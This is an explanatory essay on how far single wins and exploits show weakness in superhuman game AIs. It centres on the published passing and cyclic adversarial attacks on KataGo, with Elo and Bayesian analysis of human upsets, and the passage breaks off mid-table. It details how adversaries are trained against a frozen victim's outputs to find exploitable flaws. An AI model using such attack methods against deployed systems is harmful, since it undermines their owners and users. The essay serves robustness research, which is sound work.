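# How Much a Single Exploit Shows About a Superhuman AI System

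## What counts as an exploit, and what it may be evidence of

An exploit is a way of playing against or prompting an AI system that makes it fail through a specific weakness, even though the attacker is not the stronger side overall. Researchers have found exploits in game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game at which the leading programs have been superhuman for about ten years. "Superhuman" normally means stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, as measured by ratings.

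KataGo is a Go program that the programmer David Wu published in 2019 and that many professionals use for study. No professional has beaten it in an official game on even terms, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. This second program is terrible at Go. The team's page of game records, *Human games*, shows that Tony Wang, a researcher on the team and a novice player, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied how the program won. Then, with no computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games on the online server KGS against the strongest bot available there, a customised version of KataGo. The method, called the cyclic attack, is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture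 the ring.

A Go program that the best players in the world can't beat on even terms can still lose to someone who knows one trick. That loss alone doesn't show that the program never really understood Go, or that the trick is just an ordinary software bug. What it shows depends largely on the kind of loss and on whether the trick still works when other people use it, against other programs, and after developers try to fix the weakness.

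### Go, and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones don't move once placed. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. An empty space that a group encloses is an eye. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once and can only place one stone per turn. A player who loses a big group usually loses the game, and strong players see the danger many moves ahead.

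Black moves first, so White gets some points in compensation, typically 7.5. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, estimates that two of them are worth roughly 18 points. Pelrine gave the KGS bot nine and still won, although a human professional with nine stones would beat practically anyone or anything.

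KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes in detail. For any position the network has two main outputs. The policy (people often speak of a "policy network") is a list of probabilities over the possible next moves, and the value is an estimate of who will win. The search then grows a tree of continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at each fork following the move *c* with the highest

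V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P(c) is the policy's probability for it, N(c) is how many times the search has gone that way, and N is the total for all the alternatives. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has neglected. When the walk runs off the edge of the tree, the program adds the new position, evaluates it, and updates the averages above it. The number of positions it examines before moving is its number of visits, and the final choice goes, with a little randomness, to the moves that absorbed most of the search.

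More visits mean stronger play, but the search can still repeat some of the network's mistakes. If the network gives a dangerous reply a tiny probability, the formula allots it few visits, and if the network also misjudges the positions that follow, those visits won't reveal the danger. The network learned only from games that KataGo played against itself, so its training included few positions that no copy of KataGo would steer towards.

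Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a gap in rating into a prediction:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus one's own. Wang and colleagues rated the version of KataGo they attacked at about 4500 when it searches around 512 positions a move. The top human player at the time was rated 3845. D is therefore 655, and the formula gives the human an expected score of about 0.022, or one win in 44 games.

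Nobody played those 44 games. The estimate comes from a chain of matches, mostly between programs, and it assumes that ratings are transitive, meaning that if A is far above B and B is above C, then A should beat C easily. The Elo formula gives each player only one number, so it cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. KataGo, the average amateur and the badly playing program that beats KataGo form such a circle.

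### Victims and adversaries

The vocabulary for this comes from an earlier experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took players that other researchers had trained to a high standard and froze them. The frozen player is the victim, and the player or program trained to beat it is the adversary. The strategy the adversary learns is an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general.

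In one of the researchers' games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. A normal blocker stops the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time, with less than 3% as much training as the runner, and without ever standing up. It fell to the floor in a contorted pose, and the runner stumbled when it saw this. To check that seeing the pose caused the stumbling, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against normal blockers, as expected, but better against the adversary. A blocker that flailed at random won less than 1% of the time, which suggests that the adversary had found a particular kind of strange behavior that this runner couldn't handle.

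An exploit may be evidence of a gap between a system's average-case performance, which is how well it does against ordinary opponents or inputs, and its worst-case performance, which is how well it does against those chosen to defeat it. Training by self-play gives a program millions of games against an opponent that is trying to beat it, but this does not guarantee good worst-case performance. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that no adversary could exploit a victim that played a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing. Self-play only approximates an equilibrium. The size of the shortfall is called exploitability, and it is roughly what a player loses to the best possible counter-strategy compared with perfect play. Ratings don't show it because they measure average-case performance. People disagree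 about whether "superhuman" should cover the worst case as well, and one explainer of the Go attack is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

A program can also beat KataGo by being better at Go. A version of KataGo that trained for longer or searched deeper would win most of its games against the original without exploiting a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore required a cycle: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence for the last link. When Tony Wang played the adversary, it planned its moves as if he were KataGo playing without search. This probably made little difference. Wang also beat their earlier adversary, which won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon, by more than 250 points on a 361-point board.

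### Not every loss is an exploit

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with two handicap stones in each game. His win in the second game was the first by any player against KataGo in an official game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). In the decider, he also had five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

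This was mostly an ordinary loss for KataGo. Shin began the deciding game about 18.5 points ahead and won it by 11.5, so he gave up about seven points of his lead. Morse told Lantz that the ring trick played no part in the match, and that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. He also said that another top program, FineArt, wins around 90% of its casual games when it gives professionals the same two stones. A human win under those conditions is a fine achievement, but a known gap in strength and a known head start would produce such a result from time to time.

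In the second game, Shin also played a very long opening sequence in one corner, where he knew the right answers by heart from studying them with KataGo. According to Morse, KataGo went into the corner because it evaluated the fighting there as difficult, as it would have been for anyone who had to work it out during the game. A player could replay a won game forever against a program that always gave the same reply in the same position, but one unexpected move makes a memorised line useless. Shin's line settled one corner and kept his lead intact, but he still had to win the rest of the game.

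The cyclic attack is a general strategy that the attacker adapts to whatever the victim does. Wang and colleagues emphasize this, and the best evidence for it is that Pelrine could carry out the attack by hand against several programs, each of which responded differently.

A misjudged position is less than any of these, because it becomes an exploit only when a player can use legal moves to steer the game into it against a victim that is free to avoid it. Wang and colleagues discuss work by Lan and others, who added two carefully chosen moves to a board and got KataGo to play badly at fewer than 50 visits, although a deeper search showed that the two moves had hardly changed who was winning. That is a real error in the network. But an opponent can't add extra moves during a game, and one who could would have easier ways to win, such as making KataGo resign. KataGo makes plenty of misjudgements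 that nobody has turned into wins, and Shin sometimes calls its recommendations mistakes in commentaries on his own games.

### Four readings of a win

When a weaker player beats a much stronger system and the cause isn't obvious, there are four possible explanations. The win could be chance, since the stronger side loses now and then. It could come from an isolated flaw in an otherwise sound system. It could come from one of several flaws that share a cause. Or it could be a sign of general weakness in the worst case, meaning that the system does well against the sort of opponent it trained with and badly against almost anyone who looks for flaws.

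"General weakness" needs a careful definition, because everyone already accepts it in a minimal sense. No computer can play Go perfectly, so KataGo must have weak spots, as Wang and colleagues say. Morse guesses that a perfect player with no special knowledge of KataGo's errors would beat it by less than 14 points, which suggests that KataGo loses fractions of a point all over the board. Such small losses don't amount to general weakness. For that, the flaws must be large enough to lose games, and attackers must be able to find new ones without great effort.

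A single result often fits all four readings, even though they predict different later results. In March 2016, Lee Sedol beat DeepMind's program AlphaGo after losing three straight games to it. The company's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses, according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016). It may have helped, but one game could not show how many weaknesses there were.

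| Reading | The next game | The next attacker | The next system | The next repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The stronger side wins, about as often as the ratings predict | Copying the winner's approach gains nothing | Nothing carries over | There is nothing to repair |
| Isolated flaw | The same approach wins again | Others can learn the trick, but a fresh search finds the same trick or none | Safe, unless it has inherited the same defect | One good repair ends the problem |
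| Family of related flaws | The same approach wins again, and so do variations on it | A fresh search finds tricks that resemble the known one | Systems that share the cause share the weakness | The known trick stops working and a relative of it takes over, until someone removes the cause |
| General weakness | The same approach wins again, and so do unrelated ones | A fresh search finds unrelated tricks with modest effort | Most systems built in a similar way lose to some attack, though perhaps not to this one | Each repair holds only until someone finds a new, unrelated attack |

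Trying the trick again in another game is the easiest test. It separates chance from the other three explanations but does little to tell those three apart. The trick doesn't have to work every time to rule out chance. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program, when the program searched 4,096 positions a move. That is far more than you would expect from someone rated several hundred points lower.

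The evidence another attacker provides depends on whether they copied a known trick or searched for one themselves. A hundred people who learn the ring trick from a video confirm that it is real and learnable, but not whether other tricks exist. Someone who starts without knowing the ring trick and finds a different one provides a lot of evidence about that.

The project page *Vision transformer* lists five Go programs besides KataGo that lose to cyclic attacks, and reasonably treats a common cause as more likely than five coincidences. This is evidence against the idea that KataGo alone picked up some quirk in training. It is only weak evidence that there is more than one flaw, because the programs are very similar and could all have inherited a single defect from the same recipe.

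Repairs probably give the best evidence of whether a flaw is isolated, provided that someone tests the repaired system with an adaptive attack, developed anew against it, and not only with the fixed attack that worked before. In the robot experiments, Gleave and colleagues retrained the victim against the adversary, and that adversary stopped winning. They then ran the same search again and found a new adversary, which won by physically getting in the victim's way instead of by confusing it. If they had stopped after the fixed attack failed, the flaw would have looked isolated. They still found the result somewhat encouraging, because the second adversary had to use a different method, so several rounds of retraining might protect against a range of methods.

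People disagree about KataGo in the same way. A commenter on the team's post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared retraining to squeezing a balloon, with the weakness moving somewhere else each time, as would happen if retraining fixed individual flaws but not their shared cause. Morse fully expects more exploits to turn up and finds them a bit boring, because the developers can train KataGo past each one and end up with a stronger program. His view holds only if serious flaws become rarer as the repairs accumulate. If new attacks keep taking about the same effort to find, the balloon comparison fits better.

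## How much one win shows on its own

When a weaker player beats a superhuman system once, the win supports some explanations more than others. The Bayes factor measures how much more. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another:

Bayes factor = P(evidence, if A is true) / P(evidence, if B is true)

A person's new odds should be their old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. If someone thought A and B equally likely, evidence with a Bayes factor of 6 should make them think A six times as likely as B. Someone who had thought B ten times as likely should still lean towards B, but only by 10 to 6. If the factor is close to 1, the evidence should barely change anyone's odds, however dramatic it looked.

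### One win in five games

Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo in March 2016 ended four games to one, which makes a convenient example. If the weaker side has the same chance p in every game, the probability of exactly one win in five is

5 × p × (1 − p)^4

because the win can come in any of the five games and the other four have to be losses. The Elo formula supplies p for any rating gap.

| Elo gap | Underdog's chance in each game | Probability of exactly one win in five |
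|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 24% | 0.40 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 0.31 |
| 600 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.048 |

One win in five has a probability of about 0.31 at a gap of 400 points and 0.048 at 800 points, so the result favours the smaller gap by about 6.5 to 1. Someone who had no idea which of the two gaps was right should now be fairly confident in the smaller one. But a gap of 200 points fits even better, and two evenly matched players would produce this score about three times as often as players 800 points apart. Based on these five games alone, a standard 95% interval for AlphaGo's rating runs from about 160 points below Lee's to about 920 points above it.

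The calculation also assumes that a player's chance of winning stays the same in every game. But Lee had already lost to AlphaGo three times before he won, and a player's chance changes as he learns. So even the best-fitting gap is only a rough average over the match.

The score is almost no evidence of why Lee won. Suppose someone beats KataGo in a single game agreed in advance. Based on the ratings, the top human has about a 2.2% chance of winning. Suppose also that a player who had found a real flaw would win 90% of the time. The win then favours a flaw over chance by about 40 to 1. But the 90% is the same whether the flaw is isolated, belongs to a family, or is one of hundreds, so the Bayes factor between those three possibilities is 1. Someone who thought an isolated flaw six times as likely as general weakness before the game should still think so afterwards.

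In practice the factor won't be exactly 1, because a system with hundreds of flaws gives an attacker more chances to stumble on one. It therefore matters how hard the attacker had to search. The 2.2% could also be wrong. If the true figure were 10%, the same win would favour a flaw over chance by only 9 to 1.

### Every imperfect player has a losing line

In a game like Go, it shouldn't surprise anyone that a way to beat the program exists, though people sometimes react to an exploit as if that were the surprising part.

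Go has no dice or hidden information, and the half point in White's compensation rules out ties, so one side can in principle force a win from the empty board. Lantz describes the solution as a list of the moves to make in every circumstance, and doubts that any physically possible computation could find it. If KataGo plays the side that loses with best play, a perfect opponent beats it every time. If KataGo plays the other side, it has to preserve its win in every position an opponent could steer it into, because a perfect opponent could exploit a single losing mistake in any of them. KataGo would have no losing line on that side only if it played the side perfectly, and nobody believes that it does.

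KataGo also regularly produces losing lines on its own, since a copy of it lost nearly every one of its training games. The losing copy may not have blundered. Morse told Lantz that he once studied such a game and thought he had caught KataGo missing a clever move about fifty moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the program's evaluations and found that KataGo had already accounted for the move. It played that line anyway because it was behind by about a point and every other line was simpler for the opponent.

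The existence of a losing line does not by itself help us decide between "KataGo is nearly perfect" and "KataGo is full of holes". Both hypotheses predict one, so the Bayes factor is 1. Learning that a much weaker player can find such a line and follow it to the end would be informative.

In games with hidden information, even a perfect player loses sometimes. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time, and it loses a third of its games to any opponent, even one who always picks rock. Fog of War chess is a much larger game of the same kind. Each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, nobody announces a check, and the game ends when someone captures a king. Players have to guess what their opponent is doing and sometimes vary their own moves at random to avoid being predictable.

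Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. They point out that an occasional loss to an opponent who moves at random would not alone show that Obscuro plays badly, since an exact equilibrium player would also lose to such an opponent now and then. The only realistic way for Obscuro to lose is to an early queen check from the edge of the board, which it very occasionally leaves undefended. Obscuro won all 1,000 games they then ran against a random mover, which suggests that the random mover's chance of winning is below about 0.3% a game, though probably not zero.

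Obscuro's results against people are an example of a superhuman record in such a game. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength. It then beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4, and the human had a night to study the first ten games before playing the last ten. Two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1.2% of the time. Zhang and Sandholm convert the score to an advantage of 241 Elo points, and with 20 games a 95% interval runs from about 45 to 490. The interval for Lee's match is much wider, even though AlphaGo also won 80% of the games in that match. Someone who saw only one of the human's four wins could not guess the other results from it.

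### Attempts that nobody reports

Often the public sees only the wins. Suppose 10,000 people each try once to beat a strong program, each with a 0.1% chance. On average ten of them will win, and the chance that nobody wins is about 1 in 20,000. The winners post their games, while the others have nothing interesting to post. Everyone does something unusual in a long game, so each winner will remember doing so and may sincerely believe they have found the program's weakness.

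A reported win is weaker evidence when failed attempts go unreported, because it shows only that somebody won. If one person announces a single attempt and then wins, the win favours a 0.1% chance of success per attempt over a 0.01% chance by a Bayes factor of 10. If 10,000 people have tried and the news is only that at least one succeeded, the probability of that result is nearly 100% under the higher figure and about 63% under the lower, so the factor falls to 1.6. With enough unreported attempts, it falls almost to 1.

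Professional Go regularly produces wins of this kind. Morse told Lantz that any professional can challenge the program FineArt on the Fox Go server with two handicap stones, at a minute a move, and that the games are popular with spectators. FineArt wins around 90% of these games, so humans would win about a hundred in a thousand. Someone could fill a video channel with these genuine wins and give the impression that FineArt was failing.

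The remedy is to know how many attempts there were, or to know about the attempt before it happens. Kellin Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games on KGS are far stronger evidence than 14 wins from an unknown number of games. Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo was public before it began, so nobody picked it out afterwards because he had won. 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reported the handicap and the prize on 1 July, more than two weeks before the first game.

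### Lee Sedol's fourth game

Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played move 78, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* calls it the most celebrated move in modern Go. Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances was still about 70% at that point and only collapsed around move 87. Hassabis later said that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing move 78 at about 1 in 10,000.

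We learn more from these details than from the score. AlphaGo's search, like KataGo's, spent few visits on moves that its policy gave a tiny probability. Lee's move was one of these, and the value network misjudged the positions that followed it. AlphaGo therefore had a real defect in how it handled that position, and Lee didn't win just because the stronger side happened to play badly.

A single game can't show how common such positions were. AlphaGo may have gone wrong in a few rare, complicated positions that only a player like Lee could create, or there may have been thousands of similar ones. The public never saw anyone try the idea behind move 78 repeatedly against the same version. AlphaGo won the fifth game, and DeepMind went on to build stronger versions.

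One of those versions beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017, and another, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Live in the Future adds that Ke's closest game was decided by half a point and that DeepMind then retired the program. Morse told Lantz that in hindsight Ke had no chance, though people still gave him one before the match. Their belief was understandable, because AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee fits a gap of 200 rating points very well. But the version Lee had beaten once was more than a year old by the time Ke played.

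The record doesn't show that DeepMind had removed the defect, though. Ke and AlphaGo Zero were both trying to play good Go, and a hundred wins over such an opponent are evidence about average-case performance. KataGo, which has the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero, also beat everyone at ordinary Go, but it lost to a program that researchers had trained to do something else.

### Shin Jinseo's match with KataGo

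Shin's 2–1 win over KataGo, ten years after Lee's win, at first looked far more surprising. The top human was 655 points below KataGo by the ratings that Wang and colleagues used. A player that far behind would win exactly two out of three even games about once in 670 matches.

Shin had two handicap stones and far more time to think than KataGo. The organisers also stopped KataGo from computing while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The teaching site Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the stones and the extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. If they did, Shin would win 2–1 in three matches out of eight, and KataGo would win 2–1 just as often. Those would be the two most likely results, whereas Shin should almost never win 2–1 in even games.

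KataGo won the first game on 17 July, when Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). On move three, KataGo played its second stone in a very strange place. According to Morse, in the interview with Lantz, Shin took this as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit him, and he played too cautiously. Later he felt he had to make up for it, so he dived into the centre and started a fight, which is usually a mistake against a Go program.

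In the second game, two days later, Shin planned to use a long corner sequence he had memorised, known as the flying knife. It filled a large part of the board before KataGo could complicate the position there. According to 羊城晚报, the purpose was to leave the program less space to catch up. Shin said afterwards that the plan had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middle of the game and at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

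Shin won the third game, on 21 July, by 11.5 points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. KataGo changed its opening for this game, but 信報財經新聞 reported no fierce fighting in the middle. Morse thinks Shin deliberately gave up a point of his lead here and there for a simpler position, in which he was less likely to lose a lot at once.

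Shin didn't need a hidden flaw in KataGo to win two of the three games. The difference between these conditions and ordinary handicap games is a more likely cause. If Shin had only the 10% chance per game that professionals have against FineArt, he would win exactly two games out of three 2.7% of the time. The result favours "about even under these conditions" over "10% a game" by about 14 to 1. But few people would have given the world's best player only a 10% chance beforehand, when he had five hours to think and the program was playing below its strongest settings.

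Live in the Future estimates how far KataGo outplayed Shin by subtracting his winning margins from his 18-point start. This gives at least 18 points in the first game, about 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. The site suggests that the gap between humans and programs depends heavily on how the human plays. That may well be true, but three games are very few, as the site admits, and the final margin is a poor measure of skill in a handicap game. A player who gives up points on purpose to stay safe looks weaker than he is, and a program that is behind and takes no risks may also score worse than it could. The site also quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is impossible at this point, which is a better guide to his chances without a handicap than the margins are.

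### Was there any exploit in it?

Shin did not use the known exploit, the ring trick. Morse thinks that Shin could have tried it, but that this would have been "lame" and that the obvious versions no longer work.

Live in the Future does quote Shin on a different kind of weakness. He says AI is "too perfect" and won't gamble on an unlikely move even when it is losing. This matters a lot in handicap games, where the stronger player needs to set traps to catch up, as strong humans do all the time when they give stones to weaker players. A program that starts 18 points behind and chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will answer each one correctly is unlikely to set traps.

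KataGo has a setting for playing weaker opponents, which makes it play aggressive moves that would be too risky against an equal. Morse explained to Lantz that the developers trained KataGo for this by having copies with many visits play copies with few, so that it learned which aggressive moves a shallower search can't refute. Morse isn't certain how far the organisers turned the setting down for this match, but he finds the odd move in the first game very hard to explain if it was off.

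Shin's strategy fits a specific weakness, but the developers had known about that weakness for years and had largely dealt with it in a mode that the match didn't fully use. The sponsors have talked about turning that mode on next year and letting KataGo compute during Shin's turns, still with two stones. If Shin wins again under those conditions, it will be harder to attribute the result to the settings.

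Many people who heard about the match couldn't have made any of these allowances. The two-stone handicap appeared in the headline of 천 but not in those of 서울신문 or 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. In English, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* left the handicap out of both its headline and its opening lines. A reader who takes such a headline at face value will think that something with odds of about 1 in 670 has happened. They may then reasonably look for a dramatic explanation, such as a secret flaw or a sudden jump in human ability, though none is needed.

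### A win that went out of date

In July 2025, a human beat an OpenAI model with no handicap in the final of the AtCoder World Tour. AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. In the final's heuristic division, contestants spend ten hours on one optimisation problem that nobody can solve perfectly in practice, and the best score wins. The model competed against some of the world's top programmers and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI. He wrote afterwards that humanity had prevailed for now.

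Dębiak won by writing a better solution to the same problem, not by making the model fail, so this wasn't an exploit either. His win was good evidence that OpenAI's model was not yet reliably better than the best human at this kind of work. But it was one contest with one problem, and the model finished ahead of every other human finalist, so even at the time the result didn't show a comfortable human lead.

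Two months after Dębiak's win, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems under the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest's world finals, where the best university team solved 11. In December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, against hundreds of human entrants. Neither was a rematch, since the university finals set a different kind of problem and the December contest was shorter and open to anyone. Still, anyone who cites Dębiak's win today as evidence of what AI can't do is relying on a result about a model that is several generations old.

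Wins that come from ordinary strength go out of date because developers are working to increase that strength in their systems. A win that comes from a specific flaw can last longer, because more of the usual training may make a system better against ordinary opponents without correcting the flaw, if those opponents never expose it.

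## The cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo

Researchers discovered the cyclic attack in a 2022–2023 project whose sole purpose was to find a way to beat KataGo. The attack is easier to interpret than a famous upset because they published what they tried, how much computation it took and how often it worked.

In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues described an attack that tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Many Go players thought this shouldn't count. The team then blocked that attack and trained a new adversary, which learned the cyclic attack. Their July 2023 conference paper covers both attacks. Its results are for a KataGo network from 2022, and the developers have since released newer ones.

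### Training a program to beat KataGo

The attackers could give KataGo's neural network any position and read its output, but they didn't use the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Those weights stayed fixed throughout the attack, and the attackers' adversary program could make only legal moves. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access to it.

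KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against KataGo, a method the team calls victim-play. The adversary trained only on positions where it was to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was smaller than KataGo's, which does about 48 times as much arithmetic to evaluate a position.

The most important change was to the search. An ordinary Go program looks ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does, which would be inaccurate for an adversary playing KataGo. The adversary's search therefore uses much the same formula as KataGo's for the adversary's turns, but for KataGo's turns it draws a move at random using the probabilities from KataGo's policy.

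Suppose a trap wins unless the opponent replies on one particular point. A strong player would find the reply, so an ordinary search soon stops exploring the trap. But if KataGo's policy gives the reply a probability of only 3%, the adversary's search estimates the trap's chance of winning at about 97%, even though the move may be terrible against everyone else.

This shortcut treats KataGo as if it played without searching, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. The team also built an exact version, which runs KataGo's own search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this needs far more computation. When the adversary examines 600 positions a move, simulating even 100 visits of KataGo's search adds about 60,000 more. The team therefore used the shortcut for training and for most matches.

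An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the team could start the adversary against an early, weak one and move it to stronger opponents once it was winning often enough. The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The first eleven used increasingly strong networks without search, and the rest used the strongest network with increasing numbers of visits, up to 131,072 a move. To advance, the adversary had to win more than half its games in the early stages and 75% in the later ones.

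### The passing attack

In Go a player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The first adversary took one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, placed a few weak stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo was far ahead, so it passed too.

At this point, two human players would agree that the weak stones were dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them, and take them off the board. Programs need a scoring rule that doesn't depend on agreement. The team used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The weak stones touched KataGo's big area, so the empty points there counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

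This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a graphics processor used in data centres. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed at most about 0.13% as much computation.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of the games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% every time, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so the positions weren't too hard for a neural network to judge, but KataGo's network hadn't learned to do so.

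Much cruder attacks sometimes worked too. A script that put stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. An older KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a script that played random legal moves.

The passing attack stops working once KataGo searches a little. Even when it could model its victim exactly, the adversary won 87.8% of games when KataGo used 8 visits a move but only 8% when KataGo used 16. The 2022 version of the paper had reported higher win rates, including 54% at 64 visits, a level of play the team then considered comparable to the best humans. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* reported that KataGo's creator, David Wu, had tried to reproduce the bad passes and found that a tiny amount of search stopped them. The team later repeated its tests with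 settings closer to those of real matches and published the lower figures. The team's ratings would put KataGo with 8 visits somewhere in the world's top 500, so the passing attack beat a very strong program but not a superhuman one.

### The argument over scoring

The obvious objection is that KataGo had really won, since anyone who plays Go would look at the final boards and judge it the winner. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* and say that the adversary still loses to KataGo if the games are judged realistically. A commenter on LessWrong compared the attack to inventing a rule that five stones in a row win and then beating KataGo under that rule.

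Kellin Pelrine was among the sceptics before he joined the team. In xutw21's Reddit thread of the same title, he said he suspected that the adversary was attacking the documentation and interpretation of the scoring rules rather than the model.

The researchers scored the games with KataGo's own scoring code and set KataGo to play by the same rules. If the rules had differed, the objection would be decisive. KataGo had also trained under these rules. Wu estimated that a few percent of its training games used exactly these rules, or perhaps 10% or 20% if one includes games whose rules differed only in ways that shouldn't matter here. The team had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass more readily as a courtesy to human opponents.

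KataGo's training rules do remove dead stones automatically, but only from "pass-alive" territory. Pelrine at first thought this included the areas where the adversary had left its stones. Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, explained that the term is much stricter than it sounds, because the territory has to survive even if its owner passes forever and the opponent keeps playing. KataGo's loosely held areas would not survive that. Pelrine then agreed that there was probably more to the attack than a quirk of the rules.

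Another critic, on LessWrong, withdrew his objection after someone pointed out that the trick stops working when KataGo searches more. This is probably the best reply to the scoring objection. The rules are the same with and without search, so if KataGo had been passing to get a human-style result, extra search should have made no difference.

A milder objection, from a LessWrong commenter, is that positions like these are probably rare in KataGo's training, and that the network is meant to suggest moves to the search, which catches the mistake. Training the network to recognise such odd positions might make it a little worse at normal Go. This objection seems right about how much the flaw mattered in practice. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's own account, suggests that the flaw may have lasted for years partly because it never affected games between KataGo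 and humans.

Tony Wang accepted part of this. In a LessWrong reply that Mind Matters (2022) quotes, he wrote that KataGo can recognise the danger but lacks the foresight to avoid it when its search is very small. He added that the team had promising early results with attacks that didn't rely on odd rules, which made him think the problem was more general. He stated this view publicly before the team published the cyclic attack.

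To avoid the scoring issue, the team changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed early.

The defence was clumsy and lengthened the average game against the adversary from 95 moves to 421. It also created a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses their stones, the right choice is to pass, but the defended KataGo had to move. The team trained one adversary that learned to set up these standoffs repeatedly. That adversary lost to the ordinary KataGo, so its exploit is evidence only about the defence.

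### The cyclic attack

FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the team worked, writes in *Pass attack* that the defence was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on passing. The defence worked, though the next adversary didn't find the ring trick immediately. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with stones that KataGo could have captured but often didn't. The group was usually not a ring. This strategy beat KataGo's network on its own, but almost never beat KataGo with 4,096 visits.

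From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings. It still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set its traps further ahead. The team measured this by finding the last move at which KataGo could have prevented the capture and counting how many moves later the capture could come. The average was 6.4 moves in games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in games that the finished adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits.

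| Victim | Games won by the finished cyclic adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo without search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
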